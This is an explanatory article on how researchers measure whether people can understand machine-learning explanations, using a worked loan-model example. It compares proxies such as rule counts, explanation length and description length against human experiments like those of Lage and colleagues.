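# Measuring whether people can understand an explanation: length, number of rules and original features

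## What does it mean to understand a model's explanation?

A machine-learning model is a program that uses patterns learned from past data to turn inputs into an output, such as a decision or a forecast. Many of the most accurate models, including neural networks, combine their inputs in so many steps that nobody can follow the whole calculation behind an output. The field of explainable AI, or interpretable machine learning, tries to supply explanations, which are statements of why a model gives the outputs it does, either for one case or for the whole model. A lender may need an explanation to justify a refusal to an applicant, and an auditor may need one to look for discrimination.

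An explanation helps people only if they understand it, and testing whether they do requires an experiment with human readers. Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a substitute, or proxy, from the explanation alone. Common proxies are the explanation's length, the number of rules in it, and whether its features (the model's inputs) are in their original recorded form or constructed from other features. Judging these proxies requires a definition of understanding that does not already include them.

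### One loan model in several forms

Suppose a lender decides on small loans from three facts about the applicant: yearly income, existing debt, and the number of payments missed in the past two years. The whole model fits in a decision list, which is a series of rules that the reader takes in a fixed order, stopping at the first one that applies:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments, refuse.
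2. Otherwise, if income is at least $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debt is under $5,000, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision set does without the order. It would approve anyone who missed fewer than three payments and earns at least $40,000, approve anyone who missed fewer than three payments and owes under $5,000, and refuse everybody else. Each approving rule now makes sense by itself, at the price of a repeated condition. A decision tree arranges the same tests as branching questions:

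```
Three or more missed payments?
  yes: refuse
  no:  Income at least $40,000?
         yes: approve
         no:  Debt under $5,000?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
```

The model can also be written as a weighted sum. An applicant gets two points for fewer than three missed payments, one point for an income of at least $40,000 and one point for a debt under $5,000, and is approved with three points or more. The list, set, tree and sum give the same decision for every applicant, but the reader has to do different work to reach it. If an applicant has four missed payments, a reader using the tree is done after one question, while a reader using the sum has to add up points.

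A feature attribution, by contrast, gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single output. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes a method, EXPLAIN, that calculates this number by "hiding" the feature's value and measuring how much the output changes. Suppose 80% of applicants missed fewer than three payments, half earn at least $40,000 and 40% owe under $5,000. An applicant with an income of $30,000, a debt of $2,000 and one missed payment gets the loan, an output of 1. With her debt hidden, the model would approve her only in the 40% of cases where the debt is low, so the average output falls to 0.4 and debt receives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The same calculation gives missed payments 0.2. Income receives 0 because her low debt gets her the loan whatever she earns.

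If her income rises to $50,000, EXPLAIN gives 0 to both income and debt, since either alone is now enough for approval. Robnik-Šikonja acknowledges this weakness of hiding one value at a time. The alternative method IME considers every subset of the features and computes the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. If the three facts vary independently, IME gives income and debt 0.13 each and missed payments 0.18. The two methods thus give different attributions for the same applicant and model, so a reader cannot interpret a zero without knowing which method produced it.

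A deeper difference between attributions and the other forms is that a list of attributions does not by itself give the reader a way to produce an output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes this point, and uses the term function-based for explanations that do. Knowing that debt contributed 0.6 for one applicant is not enough to work out the model's output for the next.

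### Comprehensibility and what it leaves out

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, took their definition of understanding from school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a short text, answers questions about it, and scores the share of correct answers. They replaced the text with a logic program. In their illustration the program defines an unnamed relation, p, which holds between two people when the first is a parent of a parent of the second. It also records that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The participant must say whether p holds between John and Harry. (It does: p is "grandparent".)

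The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the average accuracy with which members of S apply P to new cases after briefly studying it. If fifty people study the loan list, judge ten new applicants each and get 450 of the 500 right, the list's comprehensibility for people like them is 0.9. Muggleton and colleagues test readers from memory, "without further sight" of the program. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reproduces this wording and a companion measure, inspection time, which is how long the average reader studies the program before starting to apply it.

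An explanation's comprehensibility is always relative to a group of people, S in the formula, and the framework takes into account what that group knows. A term is public if it belongs to the background knowledge of every member of the group, and private otherwise. For almost any group of adults, "grandparent" is public and "p" is private, even though both could label the same rule.

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) made the definition comparative in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call one model more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes applying it to new cases. Length is not part of this definition, so a long explanation that people apply correctly is more comprehensible than a short one they misapply. An experiment can therefore show that the number of rules is a bad proxy for comprehensibility.

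The definition is deliberately narrow. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a model predicts that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anyone with a calendar can apply it without error, so it is as comprehensible as a model can be, but it is still nonsense. It lacks justifiability, or agreement with prior knowledge. One model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that the user's knowledge imposes. Similarly, a loan rule that refused everybody earning *more* than $40,000 would be as easy to apply as the real one, but a banker would immediately reject it.

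Plausibility is a separate property. Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it, meaning to find it satisfactory or right. The forecast that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and fits experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather. They also compare machine-learned rules about cities with a high quality of living. One rule picks out cities that hosted the Summer Olympics, and another picks out cities with at least one music record made there and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both are easy to apply and neither contradicts common knowledge, but users rated the Olympic rule far higher.

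In this account, a reader must comprehend a model before judging whether it fits prior knowledge, and the model must fit prior knowledge to be plausible. This is a fair description of careful readers, but less careful ones accept things they have not followed. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even domain experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to create. A high plausibility rating is therefore weak evidence of comprehension.

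Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and unlike the other three, it doesn't involve a reader. Deleting rule 3 from the loan list makes the list easier to memorise, but the shorter list wrongly predicts refusal for every applicant with a low income, a low debt and few missed payments. With the percentages above, and if the three facts are independent, that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16% of applicants, which leaves a fidelity of 84%. Christoph Molnar, in the chapter *Properties of Explanations* of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, defines fidelity by outputs in this way and calls an explanation with low fidelity useless for explaining the model. Subhash and colleagues also require the explanation to capture the model's actual decision process. The full list and the weighted sum both have perfect fidelity by Molnar's definition, but at most one of them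 meets the stricter requirement, because at most one describes the steps that the lender's software takes.

### How researchers test readers

The most common test is forward simulation. The experimenter gives the participant an explanation and an input, and the participant predicts the model's output. For an applicant with an income of $30,000, a debt of $8,000 and no missed payments, the participant should predict "refuse". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the participant should match the model's output whether or not that output is correct. The experimenter has to hide the model's output because participants could otherwise read off the answer without using the explanation, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) observes. That study scored each person on 20 such predictions and treated predicting as one of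 several abilities that make up understanding.

In a verification task, the participant also sees a proposed output and judges whether it follows from the explanation. Checking an answer can take less work than producing one. Both tasks are weaker tests when the model has only two outputs, because a participant who guesses will be right half the time.

In a counterfactual question, the participant learns that the model refused the applicant and must say what would have to change for an approval (here, a debt under $5,000 or an income of at least $40,000). This is closer to what a real applicant wants to know than predicting the output, but it is considerably harder. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on both prediction and counterfactual questions, with 40 trials per person. A neural network classified either wines or mushrooms, and the explanation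 was a decision tree, a weighted sum, or a mixture of the two. On the wine data, people with the tree predicted 74.8% of outputs correctly while they could see it and 63.9% from memory. When they had to change one feature to flip the output, they succeeded in 26.8% of trials. People with the weighted sum succeeded in 43.6%, and they predicted outputs about as well from memory as with the explanation in view.

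So the same tree can seem moderately or barely comprehensible, depending on the question and on whether the tree stays on the screen. Some of the failures on the counterfactual question may be due to the tree's imperfect fidelity to the neural network rather than to participants' misunderstanding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues scored an answer as correct if it flipped the network's output, not the tree's. Their explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the test cases, but a participant who moved a wine's alcohol content just past the tree's threshold might not have changed the network's output. The participants were also a selected sample, since another 300 recruits had failed a screening test on reading the interface and the explanations.

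Response time can distinguish between explanations that nearly everyone applies correctly, but it is hard to interpret without accuracy, because a quick answer may be a guess. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports six experiments with 600 people in total, which measured accuracy, response time and a subjective score from each participant.

Subjective scores take the least effort to collect, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. Suh and colleagues found papers that evaluated a method only by asking people whether they thought it was explainable, yes or no, or by having them choose between it and an obviously defective rival. Doshi-Velez and Kim do allow for a forced choice between two explanations, which they describe as a basic test of face validity. Because it records which explanation people prefer, it measures plausibility as defined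 above.

### Where the proxies come in

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by how closely they match real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help, and ideally compares the machine's explanations with ones that people wrote. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. The tests just described mostly belong to this level. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as a low number of rules, and shows that a new method scores well on it. All proxies belong to this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate for a class of models that human experiments have already validated, but they also accept it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

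Most research on explainable AI does not test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified 128, or 0.7%, that tested an explanation method on people. Their figure is probably too low, because they looked for signs of a human study only in titles and abstracts. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found user evaluations in one paper out of five. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) counted 362 papers that propose metrics of explanation quality that need no human subjects. Human studies are hard to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, and some recent work uses language models in place of human readers.

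Definitions of complexity often replace understanding with a count. Subhash and colleagues explicitly define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort it takes to understand, rather than its size, but concede that the formulas in the literature all measure some form of size. *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability* (2025) splits understandability into six dimensions, including memory cost, logical consistency and semantic fit. A count of rules plausibly bears on memory cost, but it doesn't measure whether the terms mean anything to the reader.

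The three proxies of length, rule count and original features appear together in a list of properties from a 2018 book chapter on explaining prediction models by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec. Molnar's textbook made the list widely known. It has four properties of explanation methods, such as the range of models a method can handle, and nine properties of individual explanations, including fidelity, stability (similar cases should get similar explanations) and comprehensibility. Molnar calls comprehensibility "the elephant in the room", though it looks like just one more property, and says it is hard to define and measure but extremely important to get right.

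*Properties of Explanations* then suggests ways to measure comprehensibility. One is the size of the explanation, such as the number of decision rules or the number of features with a non-zero weight. Another is forward simulation, which tests how well people can predict the model's behaviour. The entry adds that the features also matter, since a complex transformation of them "might be less comprehensible than the original features". It also reports wide agreement that comprehensibility depends on the audience. Molnar cites no experiment for any of these suggestions.

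There was already reason to doubt that using the original features makes an explanation easier to understand. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a notion of transparency that requires each input to be meaningful by itself, which rules out models with highly engineered features. But Doshi-Velez and Kim had listed, among the possible building blocks of an explanation, constructed features that mean something to an expert, such as "neurological disorder" in place of a long list of separate diagnoses. A neurologist may well find the constructed feature easier to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected that domain experts would sometimes prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what the experts already know to a smaller, more opaque one.

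## How are the length of an explanation and its number of rules counted?

The size of the loan model depends on how it is written and which part is counted, so any comparison of size between explanations depends on those choices too. As a decision list, the model has three rules, leaving out the final "otherwise", and as a decision set it has two. As a tree, it has three questions and four endings, and as a weighted sum it has three weights.

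### Rules, conditions and overlap

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, supplied definitions that later papers reuse. They apply to a decision set R and a dataset of N cases:

- size(R) = |R|, the number of rules.
- length(r), the number of conditions in rule r.
- cover(r), the cases that satisfy every condition of r.
- overlap(r, r′) = cover(r) ∩ cover(r′), the cases that satisfy both rules.

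The total number of conditions is Σ length(r), and the average rule length is that total divided by the number of rules, |R|. The length of the longest rule is max length(r). The loan set has two rules of two conditions each, so its total is four conditions and its average rule length is two.

Overlap matters because a case that satisfies two rules with different outputs needs a tie-breaking instruction, which the reader also has to know. Fraction overlap takes the share of cases in each pair's overlap and averages it over all pairs of rules:

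fraction overlap = 2 / (|R| × (|R| − 1)) × Σ |overlap(r, r′)| / N

The loan set has only one pair of rules. Applicants with few missed payments, a high income and a low debt satisfy both. Using the earlier percentages, they make up 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%, of applicants. This overlap is harmless because both rules approve the loan, but the formula still counts it.

Decision lists need a different convention because a rule in a list applies only if none of the rules above it does. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore count a rule's own conditions plus those of all the rules above it. The three one-condition rules of the loan list then have lengths of 1, 2 and 3.

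This choice can determine which method appears to have shorter rules. On medical records, their method learned a decision set of 12 rules with an average length of 3.17, and a rival method learned a decision list of 11 rules with an average length of 8.46. If the list's printed rules are about equally long, they have only about 1.4 conditions each, less than half the set's average. The convention is reasonable for someone who wants to understand one rule by itself. But a person applying a decision set also has to read the other rules to find out whether a second one applies, and the convention doesn't count those. Some of the published figures also don't follow the convention. Another list in the same comparison has 32 rules and a reported average of 8.60, but under the convention, 32 rules with one condition each would already average 16.5.

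Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, extended the counts to two-level decision sets. Here an outer part q picks out a group, such as women aged 50 or over, and an inner part s gives the conditions for an output within that group. The width of a part is its number of conditions. For M rules:

- size = M.
- maxwidth = the largest width of any single q or s.
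- numpreds = Σ (width(qᵢ) + width(sᵢ)), the total number of conditions.
- numdsets = the number of different outer parts.
- featureoverlap = the number of features that an outer and an inner part share, summed over all pairs.
- ruleoverlap = the number of cases that satisfy two rules at once, summed over all pairs.

These formulas don't always match what is on the page. If a group is defined by two conditions and has three inner rules, numpreds counts those two conditions three times, adding six to the total, even if the page prints them once. And a rule with three outer and three inner conditions has a maxwidth of three, although a person has to meet all six for the rule to apply.

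### Trees, weights and attributions

Researchers measure a tree by its depth (the most questions on any route from top to bottom), its number of nodes or its number of leaves. The loan tree has a depth of three, seven nodes and four leaves. For a weighted sum, they count the non-zero weights. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes *supersparse linear integer models*, a method that produces point systems like the loan score. Under this method, a model counts as interpretable when it has few non-zero weights.

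Feature attributions are harder to count because nearly every feature may get a small number. Subhash and colleagues describe two solutions. One is effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that must keep their values for the expected error to stay below a chosen tolerance. For the applicant with an income of $50,000, a debt of $2,000 and one missed payment, the method IME ranked missed payments highest. If the lender knows only that she missed few payments, the model approves 70% of the applicants she could be, so the expected error is 0.3. Knowing her income as well reduces the error to zero. The effective complexity is 1 at a tolerance of 0.4 and 2 at a tolerance of 0.1.

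The other solution is entropy, which needs no tolerance. Each attribution, ignoring its sign, becomes a share pᵢ of the total, and the complexity is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Complexity is zero when one feature has the entire share and highest when all features have equal shares. For the same applicant, the method EXPLAIN gave a non-zero number only to missed payments, so the entropy is 0. IME gave 0.18, 0.13 and 0.13, so the entropy is about 1.09, almost the maximum for three features. Subhash and colleagues call the formula convenient to compute but doubt that it necessarily matches how people think of complexity.

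The largest collection of such measures accompanies *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts its metrics into 41 groups and includes parsimony among seven desirable properties of explanations. In the online version, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) cites 51 works from 1995 to 2024 under "size". Besides the counts above, the entry includes the number of words or sentences in a written explanation, the number of examples in an explanation by example, and the file size in bytes. File size works for any format, assuming that explanations with few active parts compress better. DFKI also states, without a reference, that smaller explanations are generally easier to understand and more plausible.

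### Two lists for poisonous mushrooms

Fürnkranz and colleagues give two decision lists that show how far these counts can disagree. Both come from a standard dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, and both identify all 3,916 poisonous ones without including an edible one. The same learning algorithm built both lists by adding conditions to rules, but it used a different formula for each list to score the candidate conditions. One formula favours conditions that quickly exclude edible mushrooms, and produced short rules such as "odour is foul", which covers 2,160 cases. The other favours conditions that keep as many poisonous mushrooms as possible. Its first rule covers 2,192 cases and requires a white veil, close gill spacing, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk surface above the ring.

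| Count | Short-rule list | Long-rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 7 |
| Total conditions | 13 | 35 |
| Longest rule | 2 | 7 |
| Average length, each rule alone | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Average length, with earlier rules added | 6.3 | 21.7 |
| Different features | 9 | 15 |

(One condition in the short-rule list gives the stalk the colour "scaly". The table treats this as a misprint for its surface.)

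The long-rule list has fewer rules, but the short-rule list is smaller by every other count in the table. A combined score has to set how much a rule weighs relative to a condition. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) adds the number of rules to the sum of their lengths, which gives 24 for the short-rule list and 42 for the long-rule list. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) gets the same totals by counting each rule's output as one more part. The long-rule list has four fewer rules but 22 more conditions, so its combined score is smaller only if a rule weighs more than 5.5 times as much as a condition.

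Description length replaces the exchange rate with a code. It is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the number needed to write down the data given the model:

description length = L(model) + L(data given model)

An empty model has zero length but leaves all the data to be encoded, while a perfect model leaves none. Researchers have to choose the code because the theoretical ideal, the length of the shortest possible description, cannot be computed in general.

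Suppose the code uses seven bits to name each condition, which is enough for 128 conditions. It adds one bit after each condition to show whether the rule continues, and one after each rule to show whether the list continues. The short-rule list then takes 13 × 8 + 11 = 115 bits, and the long-rule list takes 35 × 8 + 7 = 287 bits. Neither list needs any corrections. Recording whether each mushroom is poisonous, without using rules, would take 8,124 bits, one per mushroom.

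The same code can be used to decide whether to keep a rule. The short-rule list has a rule for conical caps that covers a single mushroom. The rule takes nine bits, while naming that mushroom as an exception would take 13, so the rule stays. If the code used 14 bits for a condition, naming the exception would be shorter, and the rule would be removed.

### Penalties and limits

A learning algorithm can use a count as a penalty or as a hard limit. With a penalty, it minimises error + λ × size, where λ is the most extra error allowed for each rule removed. With a limit, it minimises error among explanations no larger than a chosen size.

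The loan model shows how the results can differ. Suppose that an algorithm may use only rules with one condition each, and that the three facts about applicants are independent, as before. These are the best lists it can find:

| Rules | Best list | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The full loan list | 0% |
| 2 | Approve a high income; approve a low debt; otherwise refuse | 14% |
| 1 | Refuse three or more missed payments; otherwise approve | 24% |
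| 0 | Approve everyone | 44% |

With a limit of two rules, the algorithm drops the rule about missed payments, which the full list checks first. If a penalty λ replaces the limit, the algorithm keeps all three rules when λ is below 0.12, uses one rule when λ is between 0.12 and 0.20, and approves everyone when λ is above 0.20, so it never chooses the two-rule list.

If rules may have two conditions, the algorithm can express the full loan model within the limit of two rules. It can refuse anyone with three or more missed payments, refuse anyone with a low income and a high debt, and approve the rest. Limiting only the number of rules therefore encourages long rules, so many methods also limit length. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), for example, caps both the length of each rule and the total length of all rules.

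Lakkaraju and colleagues use penalties in the form of rewards for staying small. If S is the collection of candidate sets of conditions and L_max the greatest length a rule can have, two of the seven terms that their algorithm maximises are

f₁(R) = |S| − size(R)

f₂(R) = L_max × |S| − Σ length(r)

Each term has its own weight λ. Other terms reward low overlap, accuracy and having at least one rule for every output. The weights were chosen for the best performance on 5% of the data, among settings that gave at most 15 rules, an average length of at most 10 and a fraction overlap of at most 0.10. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues instead build limits into the problem itself. The user sets maximum values for size, maxwidth and numdsets, while the total number of conditions and both kinds of overlap remain penalties. A more recent method, in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious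 Rulesets* (2026), uses thresholds for the number of rules and the rate of overlap.

LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model around a single case, also penalizes complex explanations. It adds λ × Ω(E) to the explanation's infidelity near the case, where Ω(E) can be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a weighted sum.

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposes four metrics for judging finished explanations. D is the gap in performance between the black-box model and the best transparent one, R is based on the number of rules, F on the number of features, and S on the explanation's stability. R and F penalize size by subtracting λ × L from the performance score, where L is the size minus an allowance c, or zero if the size is within the allowance. With λ = 0.005, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02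 if c = 1 and nothing if c = 5.

For the mushroom lists, the same λ and an allowance of one rule give an R penalty of 0.05 to the short-rule list and 0.03 to the long-rule list. For F, Rosenfeld suggests that an allowance of about seven features might be suitable. Counting the features that appear in each list, the F penalty is 0.01 for the short-rule list and 0.04 for the long-rule list, so R and F rank the lists in opposite orders. Rosenfeld recommends such metrics partly because user studies, unlike formulas, can suffer from confirmation bias. But somebody still has to choose λ and c, and Rosenfeld names user studies as one way to do it.

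### The same model at different sizes

The two refusal rules above express the loan model's decisions with three conditions in total. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) counts a tree by treating each path from top to bottom as a rule. Counted this way, the loan tree has four rules with one, two, three and three conditions, or nine in total. The paper compared its method with tree learners on 31 datasets and found that the trees had considerably longer rules. Some of that difference may come from the counting, because counting paths this way repeats a question near the top of a tree for every path that runs through it.

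Even the number of questions in a tree can change while its decisions stay the same. If the first question in the loan tree were about income, the question about missed payments would have to appear on both branches. The tree would then have four questions and five leaves, but every applicant would get the same decision as before.

Some conditions on a path are also unnecessary. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev require that the reason a person reads off a tree, list or set for one output be logically correct and irreducible, meaning that removing any condition would make it incorrect. A tree path can fail the second requirement. One path in the loan tree approves an applicant who missed few payments and has a low income and low debt, but such an applicant would get the loan at any income. Another path refuses an applicant who missed few payments and has a low income and high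 debt, but such an applicant would be refused regardless of missed payments.

Removing both conditions cuts the total from nine to seven but makes the rules overlap, which paths in a tree never do. An applicant with few missed payments, a high income and a low debt now satisfies two rules. The shorter version is therefore worse by the standard of *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020), which treats rules without overlap as the ideal because each case then clearly belongs to one rule.

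An explanation can also be small because it leaves cases out. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* reports that older algorithms produced too many rules, while recent ones often have low coverage. A case that no rule covers gets a default output with no reason given.

The danger of reading a size by itself is clearest in an experiment by Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*. They trained neural networks on 15 public datasets and had five methods extract rules from each network. These are the results for a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000:

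| Method | Rules | Average length | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RxNCM | 2 | 1.0 | 30% |
| RxREN | 4 | 1.0 | 70% |
| TREPAN | 9 | 4.6 | 90% |
| REFNE | 822 | 2.0 | 48% |
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 1,152 | 16.5 | 98% |

The smallest explanation disagrees with the network in most cases, even though there are only two possible outputs. On a chess dataset, REFNE extracted no rules, which is the best possible score for both number and length, but its fidelity was zero. Some of the sizes also depend more on the methods' settings than on the networks. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule because its designers considered longer rules unintelligible, and Vilone and Longo capped the size of TREPAN's trees to save computing time. They used eight metrics in all and concluded that these did not show any method to be superior. TREPAN's nine rules look like the best compromise here, but that depends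 on how much fidelity a reader can do without, which counting rules cannot determine.

### Objections to counting, and a reply

Michael Pazzani objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that only size matters. Alex Freitas later compared several types of model and pointed out drawbacks of using size as the only measure of interpretability. Fürnkranz and colleagues report both criticisms and add an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn except those onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. This may be the shortest description of the route, but few drivers could follow it. None of the counts in this section reflect this difficulty, because they treat "prime-numbered" and "red" as equally simple.

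The usual defense of these counts is that an algorithm needs some preference for simplicity while it learns. Without one, it could write a separate rule for each of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, listing every feature of that mushroom. These rules would fit the training data perfectly but would be almost useless for classifying new mushrooms. The algorithm must also compare far more candidates than anyone could test on people, and a count takes very little computation. Counts also have mathematical advantages. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose terms for which a known search procedure guarantees an expected score of at least about two-fifths of the best possible score.

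This is a good argument for using some count during training, but not for any particular one. Pedro Domingos disputed part of the statistical case in 1999, arguing that the simpler of two models with the same training error does not in general predict better. The argument also concerns only prediction and computing time, so it doesn't address Pazzani's objection. To answer that objection, researchers had to give people models of different sizes and test how well they could use them.

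## How much time and accuracy does a longer explanation cost?

A team at Harvard and Google tested this directly, with explanations that differed in one respect at a time. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote decision sets by hand and varied the number of lines, the length of the lines, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often a term recurred. They measured how long people took to answer questions with each decision set, how often they were right, and how hard they found the explanation to use. (The conference version of the paper has another title, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*.)

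### Meals and medicines for aliens

The decision sets stated which foods or medicines suited invented aliens, a subject nobody has prior knowledge of. One sample line recommends dairy or vegetables if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. A line can contain "or" as well as "and", so it may amount to several rules. The decision set stayed on the screen while participants answered, next to a dictionary that showed, for example, that bagels and rice are grains.

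For each question, participants read three facts about an alien. In a simulation question, they chose foods that would satisfy the alien. In a verification question, they judged whether a proposed meal would satisfy it. In a counterfactual question, one of the three facts changed, and they decided whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. This is easier than finding a change that flips the output. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

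They ran three experiments about food and three parallel ones about medicine, with 150 recruits in each:

- Size: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of every line.
- New concepts: 1, 3 or 5 of them, with or without a name.
- Repetition: each input condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in a decision set of six lines.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but kept only 367 in the analysis. Six of those excluded had spent over five minutes on a single question, and the rest had failed the practice questions.

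The paper calls these new concepts cognitive chunks. In the loan model, one could define "able to repay" as having an income of at least $40,000 or a debt under $5,000. The model then needs only one more line, which approves anyone who missed fewer than three payments and is able to repay. "Able to repay" is an explicit chunk because it has a name. An implicit chunk has the same content but no name, so the line would have to include the full condition, "fewer than three missed payments, and an income of at least $40,000 or a debt under $5,000".

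The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, according to the paper's regressions. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2* | 1.0 |
| One more output term in every line | 2.4* | 1.6 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.0* | 5.9* |
| Leaving the chunks unnamed | −13.0* | −7.9* |
| One more appearance of each input condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

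Going from two lines to ten therefore cost eight or nine seconds, while going from one chunk to five cost about 24.

Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and the number of output terms had a significant effect only for food, but their table shows significant effects only for medicine. Each line added 1.17 seconds for medicine (p = 0.000014) and 1.01 seconds for food (p = 0.003). Here p is the probability of seeing at least so strong an effect by chance if length made no difference. A value of 0.003 would normally count as significant, but they corrected for the 66 effects they tested, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0008. The same reversal occurs in three other statements in the paper, so somebody probably swapped the two labels throughout, either in the text or in the tables. This matters little because the two estimates are so close.

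### What the seconds measure

These figures roughly indicate how much a rule should weigh relative to a condition, a problem raised in the previous section. The decision sets in the size experiments had 5.7 lines on average, so adding one output term to every line added 5.7 terms, which took about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds each. Adding a whole line took as much time as adding three or four terms. Since a line already contained two or five output terms plus its conditions, it seems to have added little time beyond that of its terms. This suggests that the total number of terms is a better proxy for reading time than the number of lines. By that standard, the mushroom list with 11 short rules should be quicker to use than the one with seven long rules. The estimate is crude because the experiment varied only the output side of the lines. Lage and colleagues chose that side because people could quickly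 scan the conditions but had to read the outputs in full.

The gap between one second for a line and six for a chunk may partly reflect whether participants could skip the text, rather than a difference between lines and concepts as such. Participants could skip a line whose conditions did not match the alien, but they had to work through every chunk because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that each one was necessary for the answer. A decision set with ten lines that all bear on the answer might therefore take much more than ten seconds.

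Lage and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude from the small effect of repetition that researchers have worried too much about it. They point to Lakkaraju and colleagues, who penalise overlap between rules, and suggest concentrating on length and new concepts instead. But rules can repeat a term without overlapping. For example, a rule for people under 50 and a rule for people over 50 both mention age, but no case satisfies both. The estimates are also imprecise. For medicine, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5 seconds for each further appearance of a term, so each one could add several times as much time as an extra line does.

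### Why names slowed people down

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when chunks were written out within the lines than when they were named and defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected named chunks to help, because they break complex reasoning into smaller pieces. Part of the delay comes from the extra line needed to define each name. The decision sets had four lines plus one for each named chunk, an average of three extra lines. At about a second per line, this explains three or four seconds of the delay.

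The rest of the extra time may come from looking up definitions. A reader can evaluate an unnamed chunk within one long line, but for a named chunk has to find the definition, work out whether it applies, and return to the line that uses it. Lage and colleagues also suggest that the definitions made the explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the effect.

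The experiment's design also made it hard for names to help. Each named chunk appeared only twice after its definition, so the name saved little reading. The names were also unrelated to the conditions they stood for. In an example from the first version of the study, "windy" stands for "checking the news or coughing". A name that readers already associate with the right conditions could work quite differently, and Lage and colleagues list familiarity among the factors still to be tested.

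Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who uses the number of conditions as a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand. Suppose two rules each combine the same three-condition chunk with one condition of their own. Written out in full, the rules have eight conditions. Naming the chunk reduces the total to seven, with three in the definition and two in each rule. The named version has fewer conditions, but people took longer to use explanations of that kind.

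That first version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Menaka Narayanan, Emily Chen and colleagues, 2018), used only the verification task and slightly different sizes (2, 6 or 10 lines, and one to five chunks). Again, more lines and more chunks slowed people much more than repetition did, and people did better with one complicated line than with several simple ones that each defined a concept for the next. The agreement is reassuring, although both versions come from the same team and use the same kind of puzzle.

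### Where the errors went

None of the changes to the decision sets had a significant effect on accuracy. The number of output terms came closest. Each additional term lowered the odds of a correct answer by 11% to 13% (p-values of 0.011 and 0.077), but with so many tests, this could easily be chance. The number of lines had no visible effect.

Long explanations may reduce accuracy more than Lage and colleagues measured. They removed more than half of their recruits for failing the practice questions, and they acknowledge that this may have raised accuracy artificially. The remaining participants were good at the task and had been told to answer correctly and take as much time as they wanted. Under those conditions, a harder explanation should mainly slow people down. In pilot studies, people were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or within a time limit, and Lage and colleagues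 expect that with such a limit, harder explanations would lead to errors instead of delays.

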